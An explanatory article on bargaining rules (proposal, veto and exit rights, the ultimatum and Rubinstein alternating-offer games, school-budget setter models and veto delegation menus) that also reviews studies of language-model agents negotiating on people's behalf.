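# Who proposes, who can veto and who must accept: bargaining rules for people and AI agents

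## What proposing, accepting and vetoing mean

Bargaining is the process by which two or more parties who could all gain from an agreement settle its terms. A buyer and a seller haggle over a price, a legislature and a president over a bill, and a group of governments over who cuts emissions and by how much. Economists and political scientists describe such situations with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In these descriptions, the result depends both on what the parties want and on the rules, which set who may make an offer, whose refusal blocks it, and what everyone gets if the talks fail. Parties with the same wishes can reach very different agreements under different rules. Researchers developed most of the theory with human bargainers and institutions in mind. AI agents now negotiate prices and contracts too, and it is not obvious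 which of the results hold for them.

### The rights inside "having a say"

Someone who "has a say" in a decision may hold any of several separate rights. The right to propose lets a party choose which offer the others accept or reject. The right to accept or refuse applies to an offer that someone else wrote. A right to amend lets a party change the offer before the vote. A right to leave lets a party withdraw from an agreement after signing it.

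Many institutions let a party reject a proposal but not amend it. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, list an executive who presents a treaty that the legislature may reject but not modify, a committee that brings a bill to the floor under a closed rule (no amendments), and a board that puts a budget to the voters. A refusal is a veto only if it can stop the agreement by itself, so a committee member who votes no and loses does not have a veto. Nunnari (2011), in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, defines a veto right as the right to block a decision even when the proposal has the majority it needs.

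Compte and Jehiel point out in *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design* that nobody can force a party to sign a contract, so everyone can quit before signing. Whether a party can still quit afterwards depends on the contract. Most labour contracts allow the employee to leave, while employers are generally less free to replace their employees. An agreement is binding if a court or another authority enforces its terms once the parties have accepted it, and the same contract can bind one side more tightly than the other.

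A veto can bring its holder no advantage, as examples in *Proposal Rights and Political Power* (Kalandrakis, 2004) show. Suppose four committee members divide a fixed sum. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division, which passes if member 4 and at least two of the other three approve. If it fails, they try again. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives what a payoff one round later is worth now. Here it is 1/2 for every member. If member 4 is chosen one time in five, somewhat less often than anyone else, all four members expect a quarter of the sum. If member 4 refuses a proposal, the expected share in the next round is a quarter, which is worth an eighth today. Another proposer can therefore win member 4's consent with an eighth, win one more vote with another eighth, and keep three quarters.

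In Kalandrakis's second, more extreme example, one of three members is a dictator who can pass or stop any proposal alone, and the other two members' votes have no effect. Yet the dictator expects a ninth of the sum and the others four ninths each, because the dictator proposes only about 3% of the time. Voting rights still matter, since changing the voting rule while holding everything else constant changes the payoffs. Kalandrakis also grants that in many real committees the members with more votes propose more. But where they don't, a count of votes is a poor guide to who gets what.

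### What a refusal leads to

A party that refuses an offer chooses the fallback, which is what each party gets if they don't reach an agreement. The fallback is also called the status quo or the disagreement point. The better the fallback is for the holder of a veto, the more the veto is worth. Two employees may have the same formal right to turn down a contract, but if one has a second job offer and the other faces unemployment, the employer has to treat them differently. The second job is an outside option, something a party can take by leaving the negotiation.

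The fallback is sometimes a fixed amount, often zero, and sometimes changes from one negotiation to the next. In Nunnari's model, a committee repeatedly divides the same sum, and each division it agrees on stays in force as the fallback until it agrees on a new one. A member who accepts a small share therefore also weakens their own veto in the next negotiation.

### Three parties and three plans

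A small example shows how much the rules can affect the outcome. Three parties must choose one of three plans or none. They cannot pay one another, and each knows all the payoffs.

| Plan | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | −4 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| C | −4 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The surplus is the total gain from an agreement over the fallback, and plan B has the largest. Suppose one party makes a single proposal, the three vote by majority rule, and the game ends. No party will propose B. Party 1 proposes A, which Party 2 accepts because 6 is better than 0, and Party 3 loses 4 because it cannot block the plan alone. If Party 2 or Party 3 makes the proposal, it picks C, and Party 1 loses.

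Under unanimity, Party 3 would stop A and Party 1 would stop C, so only B can pass, whoever proposes. Party 3 does not have to refuse anything, because Party 1 can foresee the refusal and will propose B straight away. Cameron and McCarty derive the same result for presidents and legislatures. If everyone knows everyone's preferences, vetoes never occur, but the power to veto still changes policy. A historian therefore cannot judge how strong the veto is from the number of vetoes on record.

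Amendments also change the outcome. If Party 1 proposes A under majority rule and any party can propose a replacement, Party 3 proposes C, which wins because Parties 2 and 3 both prefer it to A. Party 1 cannot avoid this by proposing B instead, because C beats B with the same two votes. The right to propose was worth 10 to Party 1 when nobody could amend, but with amendments Party 1 ends up with −4 even though it proposes first.

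Party 1 can also get Plan A under unanimity if only Party 3's fallback payoff changes, to −5. Party 3 still has the same veto, but it now prefers A, which gives it −4, to no agreement. Party 1 therefore proposes A and gets 10.

Party 3 might try a threat: it announces in advance that it will refuse A, in the hope that Party 1 will propose B. But once A is on the table, refusing costs 5 and accepting costs 4, and Party 1 has no reason to believe the announcement. Game theorists exclude such empty threats with the idea of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing at any point in the game. To find one, start at the end. Work out how each party would vote on each plan, then ask what a proposer who knows this would choose. (Applied to a take-it-or-leave-it offer over a sum of money, the same reasoning gives nearly everything to the proposer.)

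Unanimity looks good in this example partly because a plan like B exists. Where every plan hurts somebody, unanimity leaves the parties with the fallback, no matter how much surplus they give up. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, gives a historical example. English villages decided to enclose open fields and drain marshland much earlier than French villages did, arguably because only the French villages required unanimity for such decisions. This difference may partly explain why farm productivity grew faster in England than in France between 1600 and 1800.

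### Private information and the moment of consent

Unlike in the table, parties rarely know one another's payoffs. A buyer's reservation price is the most the buyer will pay, and a seller's is the least the seller will take. Each usually keeps this price private, so neither can calculate the surplus, the difference between the two prices, alone. If the buyer would pay up to 120 and the seller would take as little as 90, the surplus is 30, and a price of 100 gives 20 of it to the buyer and 10 to the seller.

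The economist Leonid Hurwicz began the study of rules for such situations in 1960. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, he defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a pre-set rule assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. Votes, bids and reports of one's costs are all messages in this sense. The protocol is the part of the rules that sets who may make which move, and when.

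Participants can lie about their private information. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting it truthfully. A dissertation chapter titled *Mechanism Design* illustrates this with two sealed-bid auctions. In the first, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A bidder who values the object at 100 gains nothing by winning with a bid of 100, and so bids less. In the second, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding 100 is then best whatever the others do, because the bidder wins if the price is below 100 and loses if it would have been above 100. Economists also use a weaker version, in which the truth is best only on average and if the others are truthful too.

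A mechanism that gets parties to report honestly is of little use if they decline to take part. The participation constraint, also called individual rationality, requires that no party expect to do worse by joining than by declining. Whether a mechanism meets this constraint depends on which of three moments a party decides whether to join.

This version of the three-plan example uses the original fallback of 0, a single proposal and a majority vote. Each party draws a sealed envelope that assigns it one of the three columns of payoffs. Whoever draws the first column makes the proposal, so plan A passes.

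- Before a party opens its envelope (economists call this moment *ex ante*), it expects the average of 10, 6 and −4, which is 4. It joins.
- After it has opened its own envelope (*interim*), a party that finds the third column knows that it will lose 4. It declines.

If a lottery picks the proposer after all the envelopes are open, plan A passes one time in three and plan C two times in three. The party with the first column has the worst prospects, but even it expects (10 − 4 − 4)/3, or about 0.67, so all three are willing to join at the interim moment. Whichever plan passes, though, one party loses 4 and, once the outcome is known (*ex post*), would have done better to stay out.

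A mechanism that satisfies the ex post constraint never leaves anyone worse off for having joined. The interim constraint gives a weaker guarantee, which, as *Mechanism Design* notes, holds only if the party's beliefs about the others match the true probabilities. The labels are sometimes mixed up. The Academy's paper at one point uses "ex ante" for a condition that a trader checks after learning her own valuation, which is the interim condition. A stricter constraint leaves fewer mechanisms to choose from, and when values are hidden, even the interim constraint can rule out full efficiency.

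A final veto also gives a party more protection than an ordinary ex post constraint, which protects it from regret only if it told the truth. In *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, Compte and Jehiel study parties that can always secure at least their outside option by refusing. Such a party can misreport, see the result, and refuse if it is bad. This makes lying less risky and incentive compatibility harder to achieve.

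### When the negotiator is a program

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out the actions it writes down, such as sending a message or placing an order. The person or organisation it negotiates for is its principal.

For such agents, the rights described above can be literal commands. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which a buyer agent and a seller agent each have four commands: propose a price, accept or reject the other's offer, send a message, and quit without a deal. A price mentioned in a message is not binding, so the researchers can tell firm offers from talk, which are seldom so clearly separated in human haggling. Neither agent can edit the other's offer, but it can reject the offer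 and make its own. Once an agent has accepted a price, no command can undo the deal.

Such a negotiator may differ from a human one in at least three ways. The first is that training can set its objective. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward, so whoever writes the reward has a large influence on what the agent pursues. Bergemann and colleagues first trained models on example negotiations, after which the models held out for better terms and closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then raised the number of deals again, but the models lost some of their gains in price. The agents had the same right to refuse throughout, but training changed how they used it.

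Another difference is that software can exchange offers in seconds. In many bargaining theories, the two sides agree because they lose something by waiting for another round. If a round takes a second, the discount factor per round is probably very close to 1, and impatience may put hardly any pressure on either side. A limit on the number of rounds, such as the ten that Bergemann and colleagues allow, could then matter more.

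Finally, all the parties to a negotiation may be represented by copies of one model, since different firms can easily rent the same one. The copies' habits can then be more alike than any two people's. In their tournament, Bergemann and colleagues matched each of five models against the other four and against itself, to see whether two copies would reach efficient deals or deadlock. Copies may also share a weakness, such as a readiness to accept a bad price under pressure, and an agent that can work out how it would answer an offer has a fair idea of how a copy would answer it.

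## Two parties taking turns to make offers

### One offer and one answer

In the ultimatum game, one party makes a single offer on how to divide a sum, say 100 points, and the other accepts or vetoes it. A veto leaves both with nothing. Reasoning backwards, as in the three-plan example, shows that a responder who cares only about points accepts any offer of 1 or more, so the proposer offers 1 and keeps 99. The responder can also accept 0, since a veto would yield no more, so there is a second equilibrium in which the proposer keeps everything. The veto gains the responder almost nothing because using it leaves them with 0 points.

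People played differently when Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze first ran the game as an experiment in 1982. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (LLM is short for large language model), describe the results as a famous departure from the prediction that responders take any positive offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 37 studies found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compares language models with these figures and says that people usually refuse offers below about a third of the sum. He adds that the participants in such experiments were mostly university students in Europe, North America and Israel, and that offers and refusals vary a lot between cultures.

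An average offer of 40% could reflect self-interest rather than generosity, because a selfish proposer should offer about a third if responders refuse anything less. The dictator game measures generosity better because the other party must accept whatever it gets. In that game people give away 28% on average, according to the meta-analytic figure that Bin Tareaf uses. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different experiments, but it suggests that the veto adds about 12 percentage points to a gift that most proposers would have made anyway.

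It is less clear why responders give up money to refuse. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) starts from the finding that people are more likely to refuse an offer lower than the one they would have made. Its explanation is that people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. In its model, anyone who gives this question enough weight never offers less than they would accept. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sad or disgusted responders refused unfair offers more often. Some responders also turn down extremely generous offers, which *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes can look manipulative or insincere.

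This undermines the assumption that the responder cares only about points, but not the method of working backwards from the last choice. A proposer who knows which offers the responder will actually refuse can still use the method, but will make a different offer.

### Turns and patience

When two parties take turns, a party that refuses an offer can make one of its own. *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) treats the ultimatum game as the one-round version of this protocol and notes that a second round gives the advantage to the other side. Suppose the sum is 1 and both parties have a discount factor of 0.9. If they reach the second round, party 2 makes the last offer and keeps everything, which is worth 0.9 to it in the first round. Party 1 therefore has to offer 0.9 at the start and keeps 0.1.

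Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982 has no last round. The parties alternate until somebody accepts, so there is no final choice from which to work backwards. But the situation repeats itself: each time party 1 proposes, it faces the same future as before. Call its share at such a moment x, and call party 2's share when party 2 proposes y. Party 2 accepts an offer if it is worth at least as much as waiting one round for y, that is, δ₂y. Party 1 offers exactly that and keeps the rest. The same holds the other way round, which gives two equations:

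x = 1 − δ₂y

y = 1 − δ₁x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the first proposer's share, x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). The responder gets the remainder, δ₂(1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). If both parties have the same discount factor δ, the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ), or about 0.526 at δ = 0.9. If party 1's discount factor stays at 0.9 and party 2's is 0.8, party 1 gets about 0.714.

These equations assume that each party makes the same offer every time. Rubinstein proved that there is no other subgame-perfect equilibrium, and a short argument shows why. Let M be the most party 1 could get in any such equilibrium when it proposes. Party 2 never has to give party 1 more than δ₁M, so party 2 gets at least 1 − δ₁M when it proposes. Party 1 must therefore offer at least δ₂(1 − δ₁M) today, so M is at most 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁M). Solving this gives the share above as an upper limit. The same steps, applied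 to the least party 1 could get, give the same number as a lower limit, so no other share is possible.

*Information Bargaining* (2025) points out that the two sides agree in the first round. What each side would lose by waiting still determines who gets what, even though nobody waits. In real markets people do wait, and patience still seems to help. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million alternating-offer negotiations on eBay, in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

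Some software uses the formula directly. *GLEE* (2024) presents bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games for language models. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent for these games in which a conventional program calculates Rubinstein's share and a language model writes the message that goes with the offer. Following the formula exactly can lead to extreme demands. With discount factors of 0.95 for the agent and 0.5 for its opponent, the agent should ask for 95% of the sum, which an opponent that bargains like a person would probably refuse.

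### What happens when rounds take seconds

A discount factor applies to a round of a certain length. If a payoff loses 10% of its value in a day, it loses far less in an hour. The table shows party 1's share for different lengths of a round. Party 1's discount factor is always 0.9 per day. Party 2's is either 0.9 or 0.81 per day, and at 0.81 its payoff loses value twice as fast as party 1's.

| Length of a round | Equally patient, party 1 opens | Equally patient, party 2 opens | Party 2 less patient, party 1 opens | Party 2 less patient, party 2 opens |
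|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 52.6% | 47.4% | 70.1% | 63.1% |
| One hour | 50.1% | 49.9% | 66.8% | 66.5% |
| One second | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of making the first offer disappears, but the more patient party still gets a larger share. If the two parties' payoffs lose value at the rates r₁ and r₂, party 1's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂), whoever makes the first offer. For two agents that exchange an offer every second, it should make no difference which of them starts, but a principal who needs the deal by tonight should still do worse than one who can wait a month.

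This holds only if the loss from a round depends on how long the round takes. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, observe that a firm using such agents loses time mainly to steps such as human review and approval, and hardly any to the messages themselves. They also mention that δ can be read as the chance that the talks survive to the next round. If every message carries a 5% risk that the software fails or the other side drops out, δ stays at 0.95 however quickly the messages are sent. The opener then keeps a small advantage, getting 51.3% against the other side's 48.7%.

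### Deadlines and outside options

A known last round brings back the logic of the ultimatum game. With ten rounds and a discount factor of 0.9 on both sides, party 2 makes the final offer, and working backwards gives party 1 only 34%. With eleven rounds, party 1 makes the final offer and gets 69%. Speed makes the deadline more important. At a discount factor of 0.999, party 1 gets about half a percent in ten rounds and more than 99% in eleven. So for fast agents with a cap on the number of rounds, theory makes the right to open nearly worthless and the right to make the last offer worth nearly everything. (The result depends on both sides knowing the cap and caring only about the payoff, as in the ultimatum game.)

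Designers of negotiating software have often handled deadlines with simpler rules. In one family that Chang describes, an agent starts from its highest demand and concedes a fraction (t/T)^(1/c) of the distance to its minimum, where t is the time elapsed, T is the deadline and c sets the pace. Halfway to the deadline, an agent with c = 0.2 has conceded 3% of the distance, and one with c = 5 has conceded 87%. Other rules don't depend on time. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) describes an agent that ranks all possible offers by its own preference and moves one step down the list only if its opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. It came second of 15 in a 2023 competition for negotiating programs without trying to work out what its opponents wanted. A stubborn opponent gains little by waiting, because the agent repeats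 its old offers until the opponent makes a new one.

An outside option improves a party's result only if it is worth more than what the party would get by continuing to bargain. *PieArena* (2026) uses the common term BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) for a party's best outside option. Suppose that party 2, after refusing an offer, can either make a counteroffer or leave and take a sum w. With both discount factors at 0.9 and no outside option, party 2 gets 0.474. If w is 0.3, it still gets 0.474, because a threat to leave would be empty when party 2 does better by making a counteroffer. If w is 0.6, party 2 does better by leaving, so party 1 has to offer 0.6 and has no reason to offer more.

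A second job offer strengthens an employee's position only if that job is better than what the first employer would have given anyway. By contrast, even a small income that lasts only as long as the talks do, such as strike pay, raises the recipient's share because it makes waiting easier. In the ultimatum game there are no counteroffers, so the proposer has to offer at least what the responder would get by refusing, for example 40 points.

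### Do language models refuse low offers?

Bin Tareaf used this last case to test twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model played the responder and saw the same offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, twenty times each. In one version, refusing earned the responder nothing, so a responder trying only to maximize its points should accept every offer. In the other, refusing earned it 40 points.

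The models behaved very differently. When refusing earned nothing, Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 still refused almost every offer. Others had a threshold, which was 25 points for Qwen3-14B and 33 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even an offer of 10 when refusing earned 40. Only R1-Distill, the one model in the group trained in step-by-step reasoning, set its threshold to match what refusing earned. It refused offers up to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two models raised their thresholds when refusing earned points, though Qwen3-14B raised its threshold only to 33. Another two lowered theirs, which no set of preferences would explain.

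Qwen3-32B had no acceptance threshold in the ordinary game, but it adopted a threshold of 30 when refusing an offer earned 40 points. It therefore accepted offers of 33 and 37, each a few points less than it would have received by refusing. Bin Tareaf interprets this threshold as one the model memorized from reports of human experiments. That is plausible, since much has been written about the ultimatum game, but one model's threshold is weak evidence for it.

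As proposers, the models offered between 20 and 60 points on average, and only one matched the human mean. Gemma-2 offered 22, but as a responder it almost always refuses an offer that low, so two copies of it would almost never agree. A principal would not discover this from the model's offers alone.

All twelve models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf warns that the results don't show how frontier models behave. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested frontier models and found that their offers and demands also differed by maker. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the sum, and OpenAI's newest models in the test offered less. In the Nash demand game, in which both sides name the share they want at the same time, Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41% and OpenAI's newest asked for more.

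The prompt also affects which offers models accept. Albayaydh and Zhao summarise several studies in which models refused low offers, much as people do, unless the instructions told them to act as pure maximisers. The language of the prompt can matter too. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) pools many pairings of models in an ultimatum game with some conversation, and reports that responders accepted 92% of the time in English, 84% in Hindi, 75% in Gujarati and 69% in Punjabi. Lower offers can't fully explain these differences, because the average opening offer was higher in Hindi (46) than in English (43). Tak and colleagues found that reasoning moved models towards the choice with the highest expected payoff in some tests, but a small Qwen3 model that reasoned step by step still refused more unfair offers when they induced sadness or disgust in it, as happens with people.

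A principal might not want an agent that accepts every positive offer. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people consider it no less appropriate for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. In practice, though, the same model may accept or refuse depending on details its principal never considered. Training can also change how a model responds to offers, as a later section discusses.

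### Language models bargaining over supply contracts

Liang and Xu gave their agents a harder problem than dividing points. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that both are equally likely. They take turns making offers and sending messages for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything without a deal. Each side knows both discount factors, which are set to one of four seller-buyer pairs: 0.9 and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4, or 0.4 and 0.9. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained against copies of themselves in 2,160 negotiations. Further variants brought the total to 9,840.

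The rational benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to hidden information. Each party does the best it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs when it sees the other's moves. In this equilibrium, a buyer who opens reveals its demand through the quantity it asks for, and the two agree at once. A seller who opens proposes a contract that only a high-demand buyer accepts. A low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, and they settle in round two. Bargaining therefore lasts 1.25 rounds on average.

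| | Agreements | Rounds | Share of possible surplus | Share after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Strongest model of each company | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Weakest model of each company | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |

The models nearly always closed the deal and captured most of the surplus, but they took more than twice as long as the benchmark. One reason is that sellers opened by asking for 60.5 units on average, midway between the two kinds of buyer, whereas the equilibrium calls for an offer that separates them. How much the delay matters depends on the discount factors. If each round really reduces the value of a deal by 10% or more, a third of the possible surplus is lost, but if the agents finish within a minute and nobody is waiting, the loss is close to the 4.6%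 in the undiscounted column.

Who proposed first hardly mattered. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. Theory predicts an effect when discount factors are well below 1, as they were here, so the speed of the rounds doesn't explain the result. Under Rubinstein's formula, averaged over the four pairs of discount factors and with demand known to both sides, the buyer should gain 8 percentage points by opening. The ten-round limit should also have mattered, at least when both discount factors were 0.9, because the party that moves second makes the last offer. The models do not seem to have reasoned backwards from the last round.

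Patience moved the split in the predicted direction, but less than predicted. An impatient buyer facing a patient seller was predicted to get about 13% of the surplus and got 40%. A patient buyer facing an impatient seller was predicted to get about 91% and got 71%. Liang and Xu found this pull towards an even split in all nine models. They attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, but all the factors in that analysis together explain only 15% of the total variation.

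Part of the rest comes from the choice of model, which the analysis includes only as a capability level. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. These averages do not predict results between different models. When Qwen3-Max played both roles, the buyer got 91%, which could mean that the model buys well or sells badly. As a seller against the other two companies' strongest models, it got 27%. Google's Gemini-3-Pro split almost evenly with its own copy but got 67% as a buyer against its rivals.

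The agents also reached agreement when delay did not reduce their payoffs. When Liang and Xu removed the discount factors from the prompt and the payoffs, the average negotiation grew from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, with no detectable change in efficiency. Something other than discounting evidently leads these models to agree, perhaps their training on text in which negotiations end in deals.

Some agents accepted contracts that would lose them money, although the prompt told them to refuse. With the weakest models, at least one side did this in 19.2% of negotiations, and with GPT-4o-mini in 36.2%. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group of models and zero for the strongest. Most of the errors came from buyers who overestimated their revenue and so didn't use their veto. A program that checks the profit before an acceptance is sent would catch most of these cases.

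Requiring a fixed format for messages may also help, though the evidence is slight. Albayaydh and Zhao had two models bargain by alternating offers. When conversation was free, one model reached agreement in about 97% of trials and the other in 93%. Both reached 100% when offers had a fixed format, but with 30 trials in each condition, that is a difference of only one or two negotiations. A program that checked each message against the rules also made the results less variable.

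People who bargain for themselves can't choose how patient they are, but a principal who delegates to an AI agent can write any discount factor into its prompt. In Rubinstein's model, a bargainer always gains by appearing more patient than they are, provided the other side believes it. Liang and Xu tested this by varying one side's discount factor while keeping the other's at 0.9. When the principal's true discount factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers when given that value. As buyers, five of the nine did better with a lower one, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests. When the true value was 0.7, seven of the nine models gained as sellers by claiming 0.9. These gains are probably overestimated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, and with 15 negotiations per setting, some settings came out best by luck. The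 agents also knew each other's discount factors and had no reason to doubt them, whereas a real counterparty would see neither the prompt nor the principal's true costs.

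## One proposer facing one party with a veto

Voters can reject a school board's budget but cannot propose another, unlike parties that take turns making offers. The board and the voters also aren't dividing a fixed sum. Both may want good schools and disagree only about how much to spend, so voters can find a budget too small as well as too large. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, meaning that each party has an ideal point and likes an outcome less the further it lies from that point in either direction.

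### School budgets and the threat of closure

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled officials who want the largest budget they can get. The officials know how everyone will vote and make a single proposal. If a majority rejects it, a budget fixed by law takes effect. (The electorate acts here as one party with a veto; vetoes held inside a voting body come later.)

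Suppose the voter who decides the outcome wants to spend $1,000 per pupil and judges other budgets by their distance from that figure. If the fallback is $800, she accepts anything up to $1,200. If it is $400, she accepts up to $1,600, and if it is zero, up to $2,000. The officials get a larger budget when the fallback is worse, and she ends up no better off than if she had refused. Once the fallback reaches $1,000, no budget above the fallback can pass.

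The officials have this power because only they can propose a budget. If anyone could, somebody would propose $1,000, and the fallback would no longer matter. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters can be better off when officials may levy some tax without asking them, because the officials can then no longer threaten them with no service at all. For the same reason, they doubted a reform then before the US Congress that would have reviewed federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. A fallback of zero might raise the budget of a programme that most legislators strongly wanted to keep. Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that voters will approve, although a cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the old one's condition, provided it was worth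 building at all.

Their 1978 paper reports no estimates but proposes a test in Oregon. State law there tied each school district's fallback to its tax base in 1916, so fallbacks varied widely for reasons that current officials could not influence. In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) analysed the budget votes of 111 districts for the school year 1971–72. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts with a fallback just below that level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it, after allowing for income, the local cost of taxes and the number of pupils per family. The threat of closure was real, since failed votes had closed some districts' schools for several months.

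Other results fit the simple model less well. Above the $211 threshold, proposals rose slightly with the fallback, whereas the model predicts that they fall. Officials who knew how everyone would vote would never lose, but only 69 of the 111 districts passed their first proposal. Voters were also poorly informed, and behaved as if state aid did not exist, although it averaged $229 per pupil and formed part of the fallback. If they had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. The officials' threat therefore worked partly because voters thought the fallback was worse than it was.

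Oregon later changed the fallback, but officials kept the right to propose. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) studied the years from 1987 to 1990, when a district that rejected a budget kept at least the previous year's spending in dollars. They found that the new fallback sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets. A change over time in the same state is better evidence than a comparison between districts, which may differ in ways that the 1982 analysis missed.

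District size also seems to matter. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* reports that large Oregon districts used low fallbacks to get more spending than voters wanted in votes between 1981 and 1986. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* reports that large districts in New York also acted more like budget-maximizers, while small ones came closer to what the median voter wanted.

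### When the proposer has to guess

The same logic applies to any policy on a line. Suppose the fallback is 0, the proposer wants 1, and the veto player's ideal point is 0.3. She accepts anything up to 0.6, which is as far from 0.3 as the fallback is, so the proposer offers 0.6. If the fallback were 0.2, he could get only 0.4.

Now suppose that he doesn't know her ideal point and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. His loss is the squared distance between the outcome and 1. If he offers a, she refuses when her ideal point is below a/2. This happens with probability a/2 and costs him 1. Otherwise he loses (1 − a)². His expected loss is

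a/2 + (1 − a/2)(1 − a)²

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives 3a² − 8a + 4 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is a = 2/3. She refuses this offer one time in three, and his expected loss is 1/3 + (2/3)(1/9) = 11/27, or about 0.407. If her ideal point is 0.3, she refuses and both are left with 0, although both would have preferred 0.5.

He does better by letting her pick any point from 0 to 1. She picks her ideal point, v, and never uses the veto, so his expected loss is the average of (1 − v)² over v between 0 and 1, which is 1/3. If he offers only the points from c to 1, his expected loss is 1/3 + c³/6, so the more points he removes from the bottom of the menu, the worse off he is.

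A menu is one of several possible protocols. In Steven Matthews's 1989 model, the veto player first sends a message that binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs. In this example, she threatens a veto if her ideal point is below about 0.79 and otherwise signals that she will accept 1. The proposer answers a threat with an offer of about 0.59.

| What the proposer does | His expected loss | Her expected loss |
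|---|---|---|
| Knows her ideal point and makes one offer | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Does not know it and makes one offer | 0.407 | 0.037 |
| Hears a non-binding message, then makes one offer | 0.379 | 0.023 |
| Lets her choose any point from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0 |

The veto player does worst when the proposer knows what she wants, so an agent bargaining for her should not reveal her ideal point. If the proposer doesn't know it, each protocol further down the table is better for both the proposer and the veto player, because vetoes become rarer.

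### Which menus are best

Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, worked out when the full menu from 0 to 1 is the proposer's best choice. They compared it with every other mechanism he could commit to, including lotteries and any number of rounds of messages. Write F(v) for the probability that her ideal point is below v, f(v) for its density, u for his payoff, and κ for the smallest value of −u″ between 0 and 1, a measure of how much he dislikes risk. The full menu is optimal if

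κF(v) − u′(v)f(v)

never falls as v goes from 0 to 1. In the example it equals 2v − 2(1 − v) = 4v − 2, which rises throughout.

Suppose the proposer removes the points between 0.4 and 0.6 from the full menu. A veto player with an ideal point of 0.45 then chooses 0.4, which is worse for the proposer, and one with an ideal point of 0.55 chooses 0.6, which is better for the proposer. If both ideal points are equally likely, the average outcome stays the same but outcomes vary more, which hurts a risk-averse proposer. If low ideal points are more likely than high ones, the average also falls. The full menu is therefore optimal whenever the density of ideal points does not rise between 0 and 1. It is also optimal for any density if the proposer is sufficiently risk-averse.

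The gain from a menu in the example comes entirely from the proposer's aversion to risk. If his loss were plain distance instead of squared distance, every menu from c to 1 would give him an expected loss of 1/2, including the one that contains only 1. With this linear loss, if high ideal points were more likely than low ones, he should offer only 1. Kartik and colleagues show that some menu from c to 1 is best if his loss is linear or quadratic and the density is log-concave, as it is for the uniform and normal distributions.

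Offering the full menu also makes sense only if she might want no change at all. If the proposer knows that her ideal point is at least 0.2, he knows she will accept 0.4 and has no reason to offer less.

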